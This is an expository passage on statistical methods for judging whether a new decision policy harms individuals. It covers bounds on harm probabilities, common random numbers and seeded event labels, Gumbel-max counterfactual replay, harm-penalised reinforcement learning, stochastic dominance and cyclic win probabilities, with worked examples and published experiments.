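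In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus uses the same experiment to bound the share of people harmed. The reported effect implies that about 25% of people found work with private counselling, so without covariates, anywhere from none to about 25% of people could miss out on a job they would otherwise have found. Even with covariates he calls "somewhat uninformative", the lower bound is above zero after allowing for sampling error, so some people must be worse off.

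### Whether the bounds can guide a decision

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, object that such bounds are "often too wide" and that only extreme situations attain them. The upper bound is reached only if nobody in the group would succeed under both options, or nobody would fail under both. This is hard to believe in medicine, where some patients are healthy enough to recover either way and others are too ill to recover at all.

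They propose assuming a range for the correlation ρ between the two outcomes. The harmed share in a group is then

p_A(1 − p_B) − ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

Their example is a trial of the sepsis drug Xigris, in which 31% of the control group died within 28 days and the drug reduced mortality by 6 percentage points. The survival rates were therefore 69% without the drug and 75% with it. Based on these rates alone, between 0 and 25% of patients would survive without the drug but die with it. If the correlation isn't negative, the formula lowers the maximum to about 17%. If the correlation is between 0 and 0.5, the share is between 7% and 17%. The share is zero only if the correlation is about 0.86, the highest these survival rates permit.

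The same formula shows that small average improvements are hard to achieve without harming anyone. When the drug raises the odds of success by 1%, it harms no one only if the correlation is at least 0.995. But the narrower ranges depend on the assumed correlation, which no trial can check. A doctor may have good reason to assume that it is positive, but an upper limit of 0.5 is much harder to defend, and the argument for harm in the Xigris example depends entirely on that limit.

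A decision-maker can also keep the wide bounds and choose a policy that is acceptable in the worst case, as Jin and Egami (2026) do in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. Their method determines whether to treat each new person while keeping the harm rate, the probability that it treats someone and harms them, at or below a chosen level α.

The method starts with data from a randomised experiment and marks everyone the treatment might harm. These are the treated people who failed, since they might have succeeded without treatment, and the untreated people who succeeded, since they might have failed with it. The method therefore marks everyone the treatment would harm, whichever arm of the experiment they are in, along with many people it wouldn't harm.

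A model fitted on separate data then ranks people by their predicted benefit relative to their worst-case probability of harm. For each newcomer, the rule counts the marked people who rank at least as favourably, adds one, and divides by one more than the number of people in the comparison set. It treats the newcomer if the result is at most α. Because newcomers come from the same population as the comparison set, the chance that the treatment would harm a newcomer and the rule treats them is at most α. Marking too many people only makes the rule more cautious.

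The guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the model's predictions are poor. Good predictions let the method treat more of the people who would benefit. With accurate predictions and enough data, it achieves the highest success rate of any rule that keeps the worst-case harm rate within α. To reduce unnecessary caution, it uses only the arm of the experiment that is likely to produce fewer marks for each kind of person.

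Jin and Egami test the method on an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The control group had a neutral conversation with the chatbot. Success meant a belief score below 50 afterwards. They set α to 2.5%.

| | Treat nobody | Treat a random 2.5% | Conformal rule | Treat everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People treated, out of 667 | 0 | 16 | 605 | 667 |
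| Estimated success rate | 10.0% | 10.4% | 25.4% | 27.4% |
| Estimated worst-case harm rate | 0 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 3.9% |

The rule keeps most of the benefit of treating everybody, and its estimated harm rate stays within the limit. The last row shows estimated upper bounds on the harm rates, so the true rates may be much lower. The standard errors for the last two columns are about one percentage point each, so the difference between 2.5% and 3.9% is uncertain.

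The bounds are useful here largely because only 10% of people succeed after the neutral conversation, so the treatment can't harm more than 10%. If the baseline instead succeeded 50% of the time, the candidate succeeded 60% of the time, and the covariates predicted nothing, the worst-case harm probability would be 40% for everyone. A limit of 2.5% would then allow the candidate in only about 6% of cases.

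The guarantee also covers just one decision with a success-or-failure outcome, whereas in a longer task each action changes the situations that follow.

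## Comparing two policies on the same episode

Running both policies in a simulator with the same random numbers gives one value of D, and repeating this enough times with new random numbers gives the whole difference curve. Without a simulator, an engineer needs a model of how chance affects both policies. Either way, the engineer has to decide which sources of randomness the two policies share.

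### Common random numbers

A simulator gets its randomness from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting value, called a seed, into a long fixed sequence of numbers. Running two policies with the same seed is the basis of a method called common random numbers. Its traditional purpose is precision. If A and B stand for the two returns, then

Var(D) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

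The covariance is positive when episodes that go well for A also tend to go well for B. Averaging D over M pairs of runs divides its variance by M, as Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*.

In the ten-value example, each return has a variance of 8.25. Independent runs have zero covariance, so the variance of D is 16.5. The same-rank coupling has a covariance of 8.25, so the variance of D is zero and a single pair of runs would give the exact mean difference. The opposite-rank coupling raises the variance to 33, so paired runs would estimate the mean difference less precisely than independent runs.

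The coupling changes the difference curve, but it doesn't change the mean difference, only the number of runs an engineer needs to estimate it.

Pairing runs by seed can make a comparison much more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained tax policies in a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlation between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the variances are equal and the correlation is 0.9, independent runs would need to be ten times as numerous to estimate the mean difference as precisely. Under one of the training objectives, the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, was 0.039 lower with basic income. The paired analysis gave a 95% interval from −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes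 zero.

Each seed in that experiment controlled both a whole training run and the later evaluation. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the learning algorithm reached, and that adding basic income changed the details within that regime. The correlation is therefore between pairs of training runs, and the correlation between two finished policies on a given day might be very different.

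Running two policies under the same randomness doesn't guarantee a positive covariance between their outcomes. Adewunmi and Aickelin (2013), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques*, tested common random numbers and two other techniques on simulations of a factory, a call centre and a distribution warehouse. Only control variates, which correct an estimate using a related quantity with a known mean, reduced variance in all three. Common random numbers are most likely to help when the policies are similar. *DC-Ada* (2026) applies them to teams of robots that repeatedly test small changes to how they process sensor data. It runs the old and new settings under the same randomness, which makes the robots less likely to accept a useless change or reject a good one.

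### When the random numbers fall out of step

Sharing a seed gives both runs the same sequence of random numbers, but the runs may use those numbers for different events. Most simulators take the next number in the sequence whenever they need one, so once one policy causes an extra random event, every later event in its run gets a different number from the corresponding event in the other run.

Buffalo and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic model and a vaccine that has no effect. In the vaccine scenario, the program draws a random number to check whether the vaccine protects each recipient. It never does, but the check uses up a number, so the next person's recovery time depends on a number that would otherwise have determined something else. As a result, the simulated epidemics with and without the vaccine diverge.

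The outcomes are paired incorrectly, but each scenario still has the right distribution of outcomes, so its return curve is unaffected. A harm probability computed from these runs would include people who appear to be harmed by a placebo.

A partial remedy is to use separate sequences for different kinds of event, such as infections and births, but events within each kind can still fall out of step. Buffalo and colleagues instead calculate each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event:

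U_e = g(seed, event label)

The label might be "person 12 meets person 40 on day 3". That meeting receives the same number in both scenarios, whatever happened before it. If one scenario prevents the meeting, the number goes unused there. Any difference between a placebo scenario and the baseline means the pairing has an error, though finding no difference doesn't prove that the pairing is right everywhere.

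The labels don't fully determine the comparison, because the program must also turn each random number U into an outcome. Suppose a contact causes infection with probability 0.3 without the vaccine and 0.1 with it, and the program records an infection whenever U is below that probability. Contacts with U below 0.1 cause infection either way, and those with U from 0.1 to 0.3 cause infection only without the vaccine, so the vaccine never causes an infection. Now suppose the program instead records an infection in the vaccine scenario when U is above 0.9. The infection rates are the same, but 10% of contacts now infect the person only if they are vaccinated. So when a simulation finds no harm, the reason may be an incidental choice about how the code turns random numbers into outcomes.

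Choosing the labels involves a similar judgement. For an office assistant that uses software tools, *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) labels each possible fault by the tool, the record it concerns and how many times the assistant has tried that combination. The label leaves out the wording of the request, so rephrasing the request doesn't change whether the fault occurs. An earlier version labelled faults by their position in the sequence of calls, which Sakib later treated as a defect.

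### Paired attempts by a language agent

The same idea can help during training. In group-relative reinforcement learning, a language model attempts one task several times, and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Some attempts score higher only because their tools happened to work. Sakib gives all the attempts in a group the same schedule of tool faults but keeps the model's random choices independent. The same variance formula applies, although the attempts all come from one policy.

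The "luck share" is the share of the variance in reward that the schedule explains. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two attempts' rewards by exactly this share. When faults affected a quarter of eligible tool calls, the luck share was between 0.33 and 0.38 before training and between 0.44 and 0.53 afterwards.

However, the algorithm multiplies each attempt's advantage over the group by a vector of parameter changes that would make that attempt more likely. It then averages the results to get a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model. Pairing can make this gradient noisier. In one counterexample, an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. One always succeeds and the other always fails, but the grader marks a success as a failure 10% of the time. Each group contains eight attempts.

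| | Independent grading errors | Shared grading errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the reward difference | 0.495 | 0.450 |
| Variance of the gradient | 0.0026 | 0.0058 |

Independent errors usually turn only a few of a group's successes into failures, and the remaining successes still point the gradient in the right direction, whereas a shared error turns them all into failures, so the group produces no update. This happens to one group in ten. The updates would otherwise be similar across groups, so losing some of them entirely adds more variance than the fairer comparisons remove.

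A group in which all eight attempts succeed has the opposite problem. The correct update is zero, but independent errors create false differences between the attempts in 57% of such groups, while a shared error creates none. Sakib derives an exact condition for which effect is larger. For this kind of grading error, pairing reduces gradient variance only if the average squared length of the error-free gradient is less than a measure of how spread out the successful attempts' vectors are. In the two-action example, these values are 0.050 and 0.014, so pairing increases the variance.

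A two-billion-parameter language model met the condition at all eight stages of training that Sakib examined. Pairing reduced the gradient variance by 21–30% for grading errors and by 40–63% for tool faults. It is much less clear whether the model also learned faster. Both experiments missed the registered criterion, which required pairing to raise the average success rate over the course of training by at least 0.03, and to raise it for each of three seeds. With tool faults, the mean improvement was 0.037, but one seed had a difference of −0.002. With grading errors, the mean improvement was only 0.003.

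The final results under tool faults were more favourable to pairing. The paired models succeeded on 66.8% of test tasks and the others on 61.8%, and the paired models did better for all three seeds. But three seeds is a small sample, and repeating one of the grading-error runs on different hardware changed its average success during training by 0.05, which is more than either mean improvement. Another drawback of pairing is that a shared fault can make every attempt in a group fail. Under tool faults, over half of the paired groups had identical rewards and so gave the model nothing to learn from, compared with about 13% of the independent groups.

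### Replaying a recorded episode

Hospitals have patient records but no simulator they can restart. A record shows only what happened under the doctors' policy. To estimate what would have happened to the same patient under another policy, Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, infer the randomness behind the recorded episode and reuse it.

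The Gumbel-max model requires the transition probabilities of an MDP. It gives each possible next state j a score of log p_j + g_j, where p_j is the state's probability and g_j is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. The model then selects the state with the highest score. The probability of selecting state j is exactly p_j.

Suppose a warehouse robot took a short route and arrived late. On the short route, the probabilities of arriving on time, arriving late and crashing are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On a longer route, they are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The replay works as follows:

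1. Draw noise for the three outcomes, and keep it only if it makes "late" win on the short route. The values 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3 give scores of −0.49, 0.30 and −1.91, so they qualify.
2. Keep the noise and substitute the probabilities for the long route. The scores become −0.02, −0.40 and −3.30.
3. Read off the new winner, which is "on time".
4. Repeat with fresh noise. In 52% of qualifying draws the robot would have been on time, and in 48% it would still have been late.

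For a longer episode, the method infers separate noise for each recorded step, then replays the steps in order, using the action the other policy would take in each state it reaches. The recorded and replayed episodes are identical until the policies first choose different actions. The episodes still share noise after that, whereas Beckers's proposal would make their outcomes independent.

The 0% chance of a crash in this example comes from a property called counterfactual stability. A different outcome can replace the recorded one only if the change of policy multiplies its probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the recorded outcome's. Switching routes multiplies the probability of being late by 1/2 and the probability of a crash by 1/4, so under this property a late robot would not have crashed on the longer route. When a step has only two outcomes, stability gives the same-rank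 coupling, which has the lowest harm probability the data allow. In the Xigris trial, stability would imply that the drug killed nobody who would otherwise have survived, although the survival rates alone allow such deaths in up to 25% of patients.

Oberst and Sontag give an example of how models that fit the same data can disagree. Four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under one action and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under another. A computer could choose an outcome by dividing a line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the action's probabilities, then picking a random point. Suppose the first action led to outcome 2. Under the second action, the same point gives outcome 3 if the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. No experiment with either action can determine the order. Stability excludes outcome 3, since it became less likely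 while outcome 2 did not, but stability is justified by intuition rather than evidence.

Even so, replaying episodes can help people find errors. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes from the learning algorithm. Standard evaluation methods and the counterfactual method all rated the learned policy above the doctors' policy, although it was much worse. The replays identified the 10% of patients who had died but would have survived under the learned policy, according to the model. One of these patients' records showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. A doctor could see this mistake by reading the record, but not by looking at the average.

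### Bounds over every compatible causal model

Rather than choose one causal model, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the range of answers across all those that fit the MDP. Let p be the probability of the recorded transition and q the ordinary probability of some outcome under the other action. Without further assumptions, the probability that this outcome would have occurred in the recorded episode lies between

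max((q − (1 − p))/p, 0) and min(q/p, 1)

This follows from a coupling table in which the recorded outcome is a row with total p and the alternative outcome is a column with total q. The formula gives the smallest and largest share of the row that can fall in that column.

To narrow the range, Lally and colleagues add stability and a second assumption, which they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under this assumption, recording an outcome can't make it less likely in the replay than it would ordinarily be under the other action. An outcome that could have occurred but didn't can't become more likely. For the late robot, the formulas give:

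| Outcome on the long route | Ordinary probability | Gumbel-max | All compatible models | With both assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.33–1 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Late | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0–0.50 | 0.20–0.50 |
| Crash | 0.05 | 0 | 0–0.17 | 0 |

The assumptions matter most in the last row. Accepting stability lets an operator dismiss the risk of a crash, which could otherwise have a probability of up to 17%. In a small example by Lally and colleagues, the assumptions shrink the range for one transition from between 0 and 1 to the single value 0.6. The effect was much smaller in their larger test problems, where the average width of the ranges fell from 0.646 to 0.552 in an unpredictable grid world and from 0.140 to 0.138 in a sepsis model.

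They then look for the policy with the highest worst-case return, which assumes the least favourable probabilities within the ranges. Averaged over 100 recorded episodes in the grid world, the worst-case return was −81 for this policy and −230 for the one based on the Gumbel-max model. The first policy's advantage is unsurprising because it maximises this measure. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better on average, including for a sepsis episode that ended in catastrophe.

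Lally and colleagues used both methods to estimate the expected return of a new policy. The Gumbel-max estimate was close to the true value, which fell within the average bounds. But a wrong coupling can still give an accurate estimate of the mean, so these results can't confirm that a causal model is right about individual episodes.

The ranges also assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly, which they rarely are. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) instead calculates bounds across a set of possible MDPs. Neither kind of range would have revealed the error in the sepsis study if the missing glucose levels had put the true model outside that set.

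### Penalising harm during learning

A learning algorithm can also account for harm when choosing a policy. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) begins with four imaginary patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps. At each step, surgery has the higher total outcome but gives half the patients a worse outcome than medication would.

| | Total outcome | Average harm rate |
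|---|---|---|
| Surgery at both steps | 18 + 12 = 30 | 1/2 |
| Surgery, then medication | 18 + 11 = 29 | 1/4 |

Giving up one point out of 30 therefore halves the harm rate. To find such compromises, Li and colleagues subtract a penalty from the outcome at each step:

adjusted outcome = outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate is the probability that the chosen action gives a worse immediate outcome than a reference action for someone in the same state. A larger β makes the policy more cautious. The method adjusts the recorded outcomes, then applies a standard learning algorithm that estimates each action's long-term value and picks the action with the highest value.

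To estimate the harm rate, the method assumes a Gaussian copula, which gives the two outcomes the dependence of a bell-shaped joint distribution with correlation ρ. If each outcome is also normally distributed, the harm rate is

Φ((r_ref − r_new)/σ_D)

Here r_new and r_ref are the mean outcomes of the new and reference actions, σ_D is the standard deviation of the difference between the two outcomes, and Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. The variance formula for common random numbers gives σ_D, but now the analyst has to assume the covariance instead of producing it with a simulator.

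That assumption can change the decision. Suppose a new action improves the mean outcome by 1, both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and β is 5. If ρ is 0, the harm rate is 24% and the penalty is 1.2, which exceeds the improvement. If ρ is 0.5, the harm rate is 16% and the penalty is 0.8, so the new action is better. Since ρ can't be estimated from the data, Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

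The comparison uses a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months and given one of four drug combinations. The policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. Depending on β and ρ, the cautious policies had outcomes between 4.90 and 5.70 and harm rates between 6.5% and 13%. Compared with the policy that ignored harm, their outcomes were 6% to 19% lower and their harm rates were lower by half to three-quarters. The treatments in the original data did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%.

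The formula generally gives a different harm rate for each value of ρ, but the reported rate for the policy that ignores harm is the same for every ρ. The results therefore show how ρ affects which policy the algorithm learns, but not how much the estimated harm rate depends on ρ.

The penalty also differs from the harm probability of the total return. If a drug makes a patient worse off by 1 this month and better off by 3 next month, the penalty counts harm in the first month, but D is +2. An action can also do well immediately but leave the patient in a worse state later. The harm rate in that later state compares two actions from there, so it doesn't include the damage the earlier action did. The estimate of long-term value includes this damage, but only as an average across patients.

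Analysts can avoid choosing ρ by planning for the worst coupling. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) look for the change from an existing policy that most improves the average outcome while keeping the worst-case expected harm within a limit. For success-or-failure outcomes, they solve this by ranking groups by average gain divided by worst-case harm probability and moving the highest-ranked groups to their best treatment first.

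In one of their examples, a change of treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more, but the change could harm up to 15% of its members, compared with 5% in the second group. The ratio of gain to possible harm is 3.3 in the first group and 8 in the second, so the second group should switch first. This approach covers a single decision and needs no assumption about the coupling, while the method of Li and colleagues can handle a sequence of decisions but requires such an assumption.

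### Comparing policies within each possible environment

As an earlier example showed, a safety test that sets the candidate's worst case against the baseline's best case can reject a better policy when the true environment is unknown. Petrik and colleagues give a second example, in which the expected returns are:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
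| Candidate B | 11 | −9 | −9 | 11 |
| Baseline A | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| B minus A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

B is better by 1 in every possible environment, but the test computes −9 − 10 = −19 and rejects it. The large uncertainty comes from a part of the task where both policies behave identically, so it cancels when we subtract their returns within the same environment. B's advantage comes from a different part, which has no uncertainty.

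Robust baseline regret minimisation uses this comparison to search for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across all possible environments. The baseline has an advantage of zero over itself, so the best policy's worst-case advantage can't be negative.

Comparing both policies in the same environment is fairer but harder to compute. An adversary looking for B's worst return can consider each uncertain part of the environment separately. To minimize B's return minus A's, it must find a single environment that is bad for B and good for A, and a change that hurts B may also hurt A. Petrik and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for solving every case.

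A practical alternative treats the effects of the baseline's own actions as known. This is often reasonable, because a company has usually collected most of its data by running the baseline. The baseline's return is then fixed, and a computer can solve the problem efficiently. But if the estimates for the baseline's actions are wrong, the guarantee may fail.

Petrik and colleagues tested this approach on a battery that buys and sells electricity. The battery's physics is well understood, but future prices are uncertain, especially rare high ones. In most tests, their method improved on the baseline more than the alternatives did. It tended to keep the baseline's action where the data were poor and change it where the data were good, whereas the safety test could only accept or reject a whole policy.

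All of these comparisons use expected returns, so B can have an advantage of 1 in every environment and still lose most individual episodes, as it does under the shifted coupling.

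## Stochastic dominance and the probability of doing better

When one policy's return curve is better than another's at every threshold, anyone who prefers higher returns should choose that policy, whatever their attitude to risk. Economists call this condition stochastic dominance and use it to rank gambles without knowing a person's exact preferences.

### First-order dominance

Policy B dominates policy A at first order if B's CDF is nowhere above A's, and is below it somewhere:

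F_B(t) ≤ F_A(t) for every t

B is then at least as likely as A to exceed any threshold, and each percentile of B's return is at least as high as the same percentile of A's. B dominates A in the ten-value example, where every percentile of B is one point higher.

To connect this to preferences, economists describe a decision-maker by a utility function u, which gives the value that person places on each return. The standard theory assumes that people choose the option with the highest average utility. B's curve is nowhere above A's exactly when everyone whose utility never falls as the return rises finds B at least as good as A. MIT's *Stochastic Dominance*, a chapter of lecture notes, proves the two directions as follows:

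1. Suppose all these people find B at least as good. One of them cares only whether the return exceeds t, so their utility is 1 above t and 0 otherwise. Their average utility is the tail function at t, so B's tail function must be at least as high as A's there. The same argument works for every t.
2. Suppose B's curve is nowhere above A's. Replace each return of A with the return at the same percentile of B. No replacement is lower than the original, so nobody's utility falls, and the replacements have exactly B's distribution. B's average utility is therefore at least as high as A's.

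The second step uses the same-rank coupling. Dominance guarantees that some coupling exists in which B never does worse than A, but the real coupling may be different. B can therefore have first-order dominance over A and still often do worse. In the ten-value example, B does worse in 80% of episodes under the shifted coupling. If A returned each whole number from 0 to 99 with equal probability, and B did the same from 1 to 100, the same kind of shift would make B do worse in 98% of episodes.

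If B dominates A, B wins at least as often as it loses when their episodes are independent. Take the chance that a given return beats a random episode of A, minus the chance that it loses to one. This difference never falls as the return rises, so we can treat it as a utility function, and dominance means its average under B is at least its average under A, which is zero by symmetry. In the ten-value example, B wins 55% of the time and loses 36%.

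### Second-order dominance

In the earlier example, policy A always returns 10, while policy B returns 12 with 95% probability and −20 with 5% probability. Their cumulative distribution functions cross, so neither policy dominates the other at first order. A policy whose worst return is lower than another's can never dominate it at first order, however unlikely that return is.

Second-order dominance can rank some pairs whose curves cross, because it considers only risk-averse people. Their utility function is increasing and concave, which means that each extra point of return is worth no more to them than the one before. The test compares the areas under the two CDFs up to each threshold:

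H(t) = ∫ F(x) dx, from −∞ to t

B dominates A at second order if H_B(t) ≤ H_A(t) for every t, with strict inequality for some t. A return g below t adds to the CDF's height from g to t, so H(t), the area under the CDF up to t, is the average shortfall below t, with returns above t counting as no shortfall. If B dominates A at second order, B's average shortfall is therefore no larger than A's for every target t.

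To see why this matches the preferences of risk-averse people, consider someone who values every point up to t equally and places no value on points above t. Their average utility is t − H(t), so they find B at least as good only if H_B(t) ≤ H_A(t). For the other direction, integrating by parts twice gives

E[u(B)] − E[u(A)] = u′(M)(μ_B − μ_A) + ∫ u″(t)(H_B(t) − H_A(t)) dt

where M is the highest possible return and μ_A and μ_B are the means. If B dominates, H_B − H_A is never positive. Neither is u″ for a concave function, so the integral can't be negative. The first term can't be negative either, since H_B(M) ≤ H_A(M) implies that B's mean is at least as high as A's. MIT proves the case of equal means, where the first term disappears. In that case, dominance also means that the other policy's return has the same distribution as the dominating policy's return plus noise that averages zero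 at every level.

For the constant and the gamble, the average shortfalls are:

| Threshold t | −20 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H_A(t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| H_B(t) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.55 | 1.6 | 9.6 |

B has the larger shortfall for targets between −20 and about 11.6, and A has the larger shortfall above that, so neither dominates at second order. Someone who places no value on returns above 10 prefers A, while someone who cares only about the mean prefers B. If the crash returned −28 instead of −20, both means would be 10 and A would dominate, so every risk-averse person would find A at least as good.

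Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, express the same condition in terms of CVaR. One policy dominates another at second order if its CVaR is at least as high at every level. In this example, CVaR is higher for A at every level below 80% and higher for B above that.

Comparing running totals is a simple way to check second-order dominance between two samples of equal size. When each sample is sorted from worst to best, the dominating sample's total must be at least as high at every step. *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* (Leshno and Levy, 2002) describes a gamble with equally likely outcomes of 9, 15, 30 and one million, and another with outcomes of 5, 20, 25 and 30. The two worst outcomes total 24 in the first gamble and 25 in the second, so the first does not dominate the second, and it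 still would not if the million were ten billion.

### Curves that almost dominate

Leshno and Levy regard such cases as a defect of the strict rules. In another example, one option pays a dollar for certain and the other pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. Neither option dominates the other at either order, because someone who places no value on money beyond the first dollar would take the certain dollar. Leshno and Levy doubt such a person exists and propose a rule that leaves out extreme preferences.

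Their rule, almost stochastic dominance, tolerates a small violation. For first-order dominance of B over A, the violation ratio is

ε = (area between the CDFs where B's is higher) / (total area between the CDFs)

The ratio is zero under strict dominance and below one half whenever B has the higher mean. For the million-dollar gamble, it is about one in a hundred million. For the constant and the gamble, it is 1.5/3.4, or 0.44, so B's advantage is only slightly larger than the violation.

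The ratio gives a condition on preferences. The difference in average utility is the gap between the curves, weighted at each return by the value of an extra point there. So B is at least as good for anyone who values an extra point at most (1 − ε)/ε times as much at one return as at any other. This limit is about 99 million for the million-dollar gamble but 1.27 for policy B. Someone who minds losing a point below 10 twice as much as they enjoy gaining one above 10 would choose A.

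Which preferences count as extreme is a matter of judgement. Leshno and Levy compare stocks that return 12% a year with probability 0.9 and 5% otherwise to bonds that return 7% or 9%. Over 50 years, stocks almost always end up ahead, and the violating area nearly disappears. Financial advisers conclude that long-term investors should hold more stocks. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that investors with constant relative risk aversion, a common type of utility function, make the same choice for every horizon. Leshno and Levy call such a function extreme if it favours bonds even over 50 years, but they concede this is "rather subjective".

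The measure of violation can also change the answer. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) compares language models using a ratio based on squared gaps between quantile functions, which gives more weight to large differences. For policy B, the squared violation is 0.05 × 30² = 45, and the squared advantage is 0.95 × 2² = 3.8. The ratio rises from 0.44 to 0.92, so A now comes much closer to dominating B than B does to dominating A.

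At second order, the total area between H_A and H_B in the table above is infinite unless we stop at some maximum return, because the gap between them stays at 0.4 for every threshold from 12 upwards. Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024), in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*, list ways to avoid this, such as limiting returns to a fixed range, requiring equal means or trimming the tails. Leshno and Levy's second-order theorem is also wrong, and *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample and a corrected definition.

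Relaxing the condition also makes it possible to find positive evidence for dominance. No finite sample can establish strict dominance, because an arbitrarily small change to almost any pair of curves that satisfies it can produce a slight violation. But a sample can show that the violation ratio is probably below a chosen limit, and Baíllo and colleagues provide tests for this.

### Dominance in learning algorithms

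Martin and colleagues use second-order dominance to choose between actions while an agent is learning. The agent represents the return distribution of each action by a set of equally likely values and compares their running totals. It takes the action that dominates the others if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random among the actions with the highest mean. This method has an advantage over CVaR because it doesn't require choosing a risk level, which might suit some states and not others.

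The dominance rule was tested in a grid world where an agent walks along a cliff. Two routes had the same expected return, but rewards were fixed on the top route and slightly random on the bottom one. Over 50 trials, the agent that used dominance took the top route on average, while an agent that usually chose the action with the highest mean return and sometimes explored took the bottom one. The dominance rule also led to significantly fewer falls during learning than rules based on CVaR at levels of 5%, 25% and 45%.

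The experiment suits the rule because the routes have equal means. An action can dominate only if its mean is at least as high as every other action's, so an agent following the rule never gives up average return for safety. Neither the constant nor the gamble dominates the other, so the agent would choose the gamble for its higher mean. Martin and colleagues also used dominance only to gather experience, and the policy the agent was learning still maximised the mean.

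Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer, from recordings of an expert, the rewards that would explain the expert's behaviour. Most methods look for rewards under which the expert's average return is at least as high as the learner's. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) instead treat each reward as random and look for reward distributions under which the expert's return comes as close as possible to dominating the learner's at first order. Their loss is the area between the two CDFs where the expert's is above the learner's.

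In a small grid world, Wu and colleagues recorded ten episodes of a risk-averse agent choosing between a goal with a reliable reward and one with a random reward. The agent chose the reliable goal nine times. From these recordings, their method recovered both the average rewards and the high variance at the random goal. A Bayesian method that matched only average returns missed the variance. In recordings of freely moving mice, the average rewards they inferred had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from rewards.

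They also tested the method on simulated robots that risked random penalties for moving too fast or tilting too far. The table compares the method's average returns with those of behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions.

| Robot | Dominance-based method | Behaviour cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,469 | 2,828 | 3,540 |
| Hopper | 886 | 346 | 892 |
| Walker2d | 1,526 | 1,321 | 1,478 |

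In another HalfCheetah test, replacing the dominance loss with one that matched average returns lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.22, on a scale where the worst variant scored 0 and the best scored 1. This suggests that the dominance loss matters, although the scale doesn't show how much the actual returns differed.

Optimising the full dominance criterion is intractable, so Wu and colleagues train the policy to maximise CVaR at 5% instead. The robot experts had also learned to maximise CVaR, which probably helped the method match them. When rewards were fixed, the method scored slightly higher than its best competitor on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it scored 7,779, compared with 11,231 for a method that used additional data, but it reached 11,239 when given the same amount of data.

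### Win probability and its cycles

Often neither policy dominates the other, so developers may prefer to ask which one usually does better. They can answer this for any pair of policies with the win probability, P(D > 0). It equals 1 minus the height of the difference curve at zero, so it depends on only one point of that curve and not on how large the wins and losses are.

Policy B beats the constant policy in 95% of episodes. If a crash returned −2,000 instead of −20, B would still win 95% of the time, although its mean would fall from 10.4 to −88.6. Win probability can also understate a policy's advantages, as it does for the dominating policy in the ten-value example under the shifted coupling.

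A second problem is that win probability may not produce a ranking at all. Suppose three policies, P, Q and R, each have three equally likely returns:

| Policy | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Q | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

If the policies run independently, each pair has nine equally likely combinations of returns. P beats Q in five of them, Q beats R in five, and R beats P in five. A company that always switches to a policy that beats its current one more than half the time could go from R to Q, then to P, and then back to R. Comparing means can't lead to such a cycle, because each switch would have to raise the mean.

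Running the policies under the same conditions doesn't necessarily remove the cycle. If the columns of the table are three kinds of day, each policy beats the next on two of the three, which makes the cycle stronger. This is the same as Condorcet's voting paradox, in which three voters rank three candidates differently and every candidate loses to another by two votes to one.

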